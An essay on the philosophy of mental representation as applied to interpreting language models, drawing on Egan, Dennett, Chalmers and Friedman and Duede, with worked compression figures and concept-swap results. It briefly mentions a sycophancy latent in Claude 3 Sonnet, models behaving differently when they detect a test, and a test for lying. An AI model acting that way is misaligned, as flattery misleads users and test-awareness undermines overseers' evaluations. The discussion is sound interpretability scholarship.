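In the book review *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi (2026) describes fictionalism as the view that talk of mental representation is a convenient fiction, much like scientists' picture of subatomic particles as tiny planets. A fictionalist about language models thinks the sentence "the model represents Texas" is strictly false, whereas an instrumentalist uses it to make predictions without claiming that it is true or false.

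The comparison with planets points to a weakness in fictionalism about models. Physicists can say where the planetary picture of the atom goes wrong, for example that an electron has no definite path around the nucleus. A fictionalist who says that a model only behaves as if it used the concept of Texas should be able to name a similar error. Replying that the model is really just doing arithmetic would repeat the Redescription Fallacy.

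### Content as a gloss

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan rejects both realism and fictionalism. She holds that the internal states scientists call representations are real and have real effects. On her account, a complete theory describes the function a system computes, the steps by which it does so, the physical states involved, and what those states correlate with in the system's normal environment. Such a theory explains the system's success without mentioning content. Saying that a state represents an edge or a fly adds a gloss, an informal description that suits some purpose. The same kind of state could have had a different content or none.

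Claude 3.5 Haiku's line breaking fits this account well. The geometry of the model's curves and their correlation with line length in ordinary text are enough to explain why the breaks come in the right places. On Egan's view, adding that the model represents the number of characters connects this mechanism to the question we wanted answered, which is how the model knows where a line should end. It also lets us call the model's behaviour after a stray "@@" a mistake.

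Egan supports the view with the example of a frog that catches flies. The frog's internal state correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. A theorist can choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works.

Orlandi objects that our inability to say exactly what the state represents doesn't imply that it represents nothing, or that its content depends entirely on our interests. Only some contents fit how the mechanism works and the environment it works in. Orlandi also asks why the gloss succeeds. If "she believes it is raining" reliably picks out the state that leads someone to take an umbrella, and not one that leads to uncontrollable laughter, a realist will say this is because the state is about rain.

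Egan can answer that the state's correlation with rain and its effects on behaviour explain the same thing. But realists such as Yetman hold that representing consists in carrying information and using it in this way. They may then agree with Egan about everything in the mechanism and disagree about whether it deserves to be called representation. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* (2025) defends a stronger realism, arguing against Egan that content has a real explanatory role in some areas of cognitive neuroscience.

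Another objection is that researchers can't choose which correlations matter without already interpreting the system. A reader raised this with Egan, who replied that scientists may use content to describe the ability they want to explain without using it in the explanation. This seems right for language models. Researchers found the Texas features by looking for text about Texas, but they could describe the resulting mechanism without mentioning Texas. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, nevertheless call realism about the states and pragmatism about their content "uneasy bedfellows".

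Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, asks what the notion of representation lets scientists do, rather than what representation is. Richmond's answer is that it lets them use the structure of one domain as a model of another. If you found an unfamiliar computer on a beach, you might think of its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and use logic to work out how its parts affect each other. Similarly, researchers use the calendar to model what happens in Llama when it adds six months to August. The calendar is a good model only if Llama's activations change in ways that match the relations between months, so this use of "represents" can fail. But Richmond points out that it would not work as a definition of representation, because structures from a huge variety of domains can model any given system.

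### Real patterns

Sceptics sometimes cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can predict what people, animals and some machines will do by treating them as rational agents with beliefs and desires. He called this the intentional stance. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay, quotes his statement that belief is "a perfectly objective phenomenon", although one can see it only by taking the stance. He therefore didn't mean that we only pretend that others have beliefs, though the word "stance" can suggest this.

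Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains how both kinds of description can be true. Imagine a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on. Sending the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of the dots that break it can take far fewer. With the most efficient code, the list takes about 73 bits if 1% of the dots break the rule, 422 bits if 10% do and 730 if 25% do. If half of them do, the list takes 900 bits and the rule saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list.

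He then applies the idea to the Game of Life, in which every cell of a grid turns on or off according to a fixed rule about its neighbours. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of cells into a computer that plays chess. Anyone who applied the rule to each cell could predict the grid's future perfectly without mentioning chess. Someone who noticed the chess could predict the next move in their head, though not always correctly. The chess isn't a fiction just because the rule fully accounts for the grid.

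Dennett's view therefore doesn't support contrasting as-if descriptions with literal ones. If describing a model in terms of Texas lets us predict its behaviour with far less work than tracing its arithmetic, then by this test the description captures a real pattern. Dennett adds that such patterns have causal power. For example, a sign saying "Free Lunch" probably draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the sign's meaning predicts the size of the crowd better than its colour does.

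This gives realists only limited support, though. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs had to be structures in the brain, and Dennett disagreed. Many untidy processes can together produce a tidy pattern in behaviour, and some of the tidiness comes from describing the pattern in words, which are more precise than the states behind them. A model could therefore pass Dennett's test for using the concept of Texas without having any single state that represents Texas. The swaps are evidence that the model does have such a state, but Dennett's test doesn't require one.

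Dennett thinks two interpreters could attribute different beliefs to the same person and both predict well in the long run, yet disagree on important occasions with no deeper fact making one of them right. He declines to say whether his view is a kind of realism. Millhouse (2021) finds its commitment to realism unclear and proposes a stricter test, on which a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can faithfully interpret the system as having it.

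That would help with the alignment maps that can match any algorithm to almost any network, since such a map performs most of the computation itself and would take a long program to write down. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, gives a simpler example. Someone could claim that an endless row of zeros encodes the prime numbers because you can pick out the zeros in prime positions, but all the information about the primes is in the instructions for picking.

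### How much a concept shortens the account

One can apply Dennett's test to the features of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic hasn't published the number of entries in each activation, so Chalmers supposes there are 10,000. At 16 bits per entry, an activation takes 160,000 bits. The largest dictionary has 34 million latents, of which about 100 are active at a time. Naming those 100 takes about 2,000 bits, and giving their strengths at 8 bits each takes another 800, so the list of latents is less than 2% as long as the full list of entries.

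But nobody can use the list without the dictionary, which contains a direction of 10,000 numbers for each latent. The dictionary is as long as 34 million activations, so using it saves space only for texts with more than 34 million tokens. Dennett similarly points out that sending a name in place of a picture of dots is less efficient than it looks, because every possible picture needs its own name. The list also gives only an approximation of the activation. SAEs find sparse descriptions of random networks too, so such a saving needn't reflect anything the model learned.

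It is more informative to ask how much a concept shortens the account of what a model does. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one concept for another in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a simple rule predicted the result: the model will answer as if the prompt had contained the new concept. Suppose that each answer could be any of about 1,000 words, so that stating it takes 10 bits. We can either list all the answers or give the rule, say which trials broke it, and list the answers for those:

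| Concepts swapped | Trials that fitted the rule | Bits to list every answer | Bits to list the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 | 480 | 84 |
| Months and animals | 34 of 96 | 960 | 706 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 | 480 | 480 |

The concept makes the account of countries less than a fifth as long, not counting the rule itself, but doesn't shorten the account of number words. Someone who relied on the rule alone for countries would be wrong one time in eight. The exact figures depend on the assumed 1,000 words, and the rule is short only for people who already know that Beijing is the capital of China. Running the model would predict every answer correctly but would take billions of multiplications per token.

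The as-if reader is right that describing a model in terms of concepts is useful, but how useful it is is a measurable fact about the model, and it varies with the kind of concept. If these descriptions were only a useful fiction, they would not have to stop being useful at any particular point. On Dennett's view, "country" describes a real pattern in these trials.

The test is less helpful in deciding exactly which concept an internal state stands for. Take the imagined direction that is active on 50 passages about Texas and 10 about Oklahoma, out of 100. If we label it "Texas", we need about 44 bits to specify the ten exceptions. Adding "or Oklahoma" removes the exceptions and takes only about 6 bits, enough to pick one U.S. state out of 50, so the total description is shorter. But if lowering the direction on the Oklahoma passages corrects the model's answers, "Texas, with ten mistakes"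 also predicts those corrections, and it may do better once we include them.

Dennett would allow that both labels describe real patterns. He imagines two people who bet on the next dot in a series, one using a simple rule that makes many errors and the other a complicated rule that makes few, and both get rich. Which rule is better depends on how much money an error loses and how much effort the bettor can put in. This won't satisfy a realist who says that the model misrepresented Oklahoma.

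### Whether a built system should meet a higher standard

Another argument for the as-if reading is that descriptions of machines should meet a stricter standard than descriptions of brains. We tolerate descriptions of brains in terms of concepts because we didn't make brains and can't see most of what happens inside them. People built language models and can inspect every number in them, so we should expect a description of what a model actually does.

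The usual reply is that nobody designed these mechanisms. Engineers choose the architecture, the training text and the objective, and training adjusts billions of weights. No one decided that Llama should convert August to 8 or that Claude should count characters along a curve. Researchers had to discover these mechanisms by experiment, as neuroscientists do.

The reply is right about where the mechanisms came from, but the sceptic is also right that researchers have much better access to a model than to a brain. They can record every activation, rerun the same prompt and change one component at a time, so it is reasonable to expect stronger evidence for a claim about a model, such as swaps across many tasks and comparisons with random networks. That doesn't mean a model's state has to do more than a brain's state to represent something. Many human skills would also fail a standard that required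 a clean algorithm without exceptions.

People can know how something was built and still describe it in terms of what it is about. Historians describe the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for astronomical calculations, in terms of the sun and moon. Richmond uses the mechanism as an example of how such descriptions help people understand a system, whether or not the gears represent the moon in a philosopher's sense.

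Design matters more to a different objection, which Nanay (2006) describes as an influential argument: a computer's intentionality is only derived, because it depends on that of the programmer who wrote its program. This works for a program in which someone named a variable "Texas", but it doesn't transfer easily to a direction that no programmer chose or knew about. Someone who thinks this direction has only derived content has to say whom the content derives from, and the most likely candidates are the people who wrote the training text.

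### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers wants interpretability to identify propositions and a system's attitudes to them, as well as concepts. He calls this propositional interpretability. The long-term goal is a thought log, a record of what a system judges, supposes and aims at. For a chess-playing system, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

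The project resembles David Lewis's 1974 problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Researchers already have nearly all the computational facts about a language model, but to get from those facts to beliefs, they need a theory of what gives a state its content. Chalmers acknowledges that no complete theory exists. Most existing theories rely on the information a state carries, how the system uses the state, or both.

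Existing methods rely on these theories whether or not researchers mention them. Researchers who probe a model treat information as evidence of content. Researchers treat how a state is used as evidence of content when they edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and then take the edited state to be a belief about the tower. Someone who doubts one of these theories can therefore doubt the log entries that rely on it, even if the measurements are perfect.

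An entry could easily be wrong, as the example of sycophancy shows. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model flatters people, but as Chalmers points out, a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The latent might correspond to a concept, a trait of the model or a goal. Its label and the results of a successful steering experiment would be much the same in each case.

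Chalmers avoids some of the dispute about minds by allowing generalised attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. Someone who reads descriptions of a model's attitudes as "as if" descriptions could accept a log of attitudes like these. The log would help to predict and explain what the model does, which Chalmers regards as the main reason to want one. He also thinks an algorithmic explanation will often predict better than one based on attitudes, but that it may miss generalisations and leave out the system's reasons.

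### Believing and merely accepting

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that researchers can identify beliefs by looking for internal states that meet a list of conditions. Suppose a probe finds a direction that separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false. The state it detects might be a belief, or it might be what philosophers call acceptance, treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. For example, someone planning a wedding may hire a tent and proceed as if it will rain without believing that it will.

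Belief and acceptance both guide what a system does, occur in many subjects and have to be fairly consistent. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one context to another, whereas acceptance also depends on what is at stake. A forecast that leads people to plan for rain at a wedding might not do so for a picnic for two. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers have to observe a model's behaviour while varying the evidence and the stakes, and that probes trained on true and false sentences are too coarse for this. They recommend severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false.

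They draw a parallel with research on electric fish, which adjust their electrical signals to avoid jamming each other's. Scientists first studied this with signals that covered the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much more localised signals, and by using those they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. The experiment with Spanish passages in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also supports the need to observe behaviour, because the lens readings alone didn't show which tasks depended on "Spanish".

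The argument is weaker against swaps than against probes, because a swap already measures behaviour. It also applies more to beliefs and intentions than to concepts, because a model could use the concept of rain in the same way whether it believed rain was coming or only planned for it.

Behavioural tests have limits too, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that Friedman and Duede acknowledge. Researchers could vary the stakes while observing the relevant internal state. If the answers changed but the state didn't, that would suggest that the state was closer to a belief and that something else determined how the model acted on it. Friedman and Duede claim only that reading internals isn't the most important source of evidence, not that it is worthless.

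### What experiments could refute

These views differ a great deal in how much they risk. Applied to the Texas direction, they would have to give way to different results:

| View | Claim about the direction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | It accompanies the answer without affecting it | Successful swaps |
| Realism of Fodor's kind | A particular internal state carries the content and helps to produce the answer | No state that changes related answers together |
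| Dennett | Talk of Texas describes a real pattern | Predictions no more economical than a list of answers |
| Egan | The state is real and "Texas" is a gloss | Failed swaps, but only against the claim about the state |
| Instrumentalism | "Texas" is a useful word | Failed predictions, but only against its usefulness |
| Fictionalism | It is false that the state represents Texas | Nothing, until the fictionalist says what would make it true |
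| Searle | Its intentionality is only as-if | Evidence that the model is conscious |

Swaps have already refuted the by-product view for some states and some tasks. Their results could also have counted against realists and Dennett, as the results of swaps between number words did. No result would have counted against the fictionalist's and the instrumentalist's denial that the description is literally true. This doesn't show that the denial is wrong, but it means the experiments don't support it either.

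One way to test whether a disagreement is only verbal is to stop using the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Searle says that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature only in a metaphorical sense, whereas Chalmers says that it has representations and goals in a generalised sense. Neither thinks that the thermostat has a mind, and both would predict the same behaviour from it. If they described only how it works, they might have nothing left to disagree about.

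By this test, the disagreement between Yetman and Egan also seems mostly verbal, unless the realist thinks content explains something that information and its use don't. The difference between Fodor and Dennett is less verbal, because Fodor, unlike Dennett, requires a structure inside the system, and researchers can look for it.

Chalmers expects disputes over whether AI systems really have beliefs to be at least partly verbal, since "belief" can mean several different things. But once we say which meaning we intend, whether a system has beliefs in that sense can be a substantive question. For instance, a test for lying needs a state that responds to evidence and stays the same when the model has a reason to say something else. Researchers can look for that state without agreeing to call it a belief.
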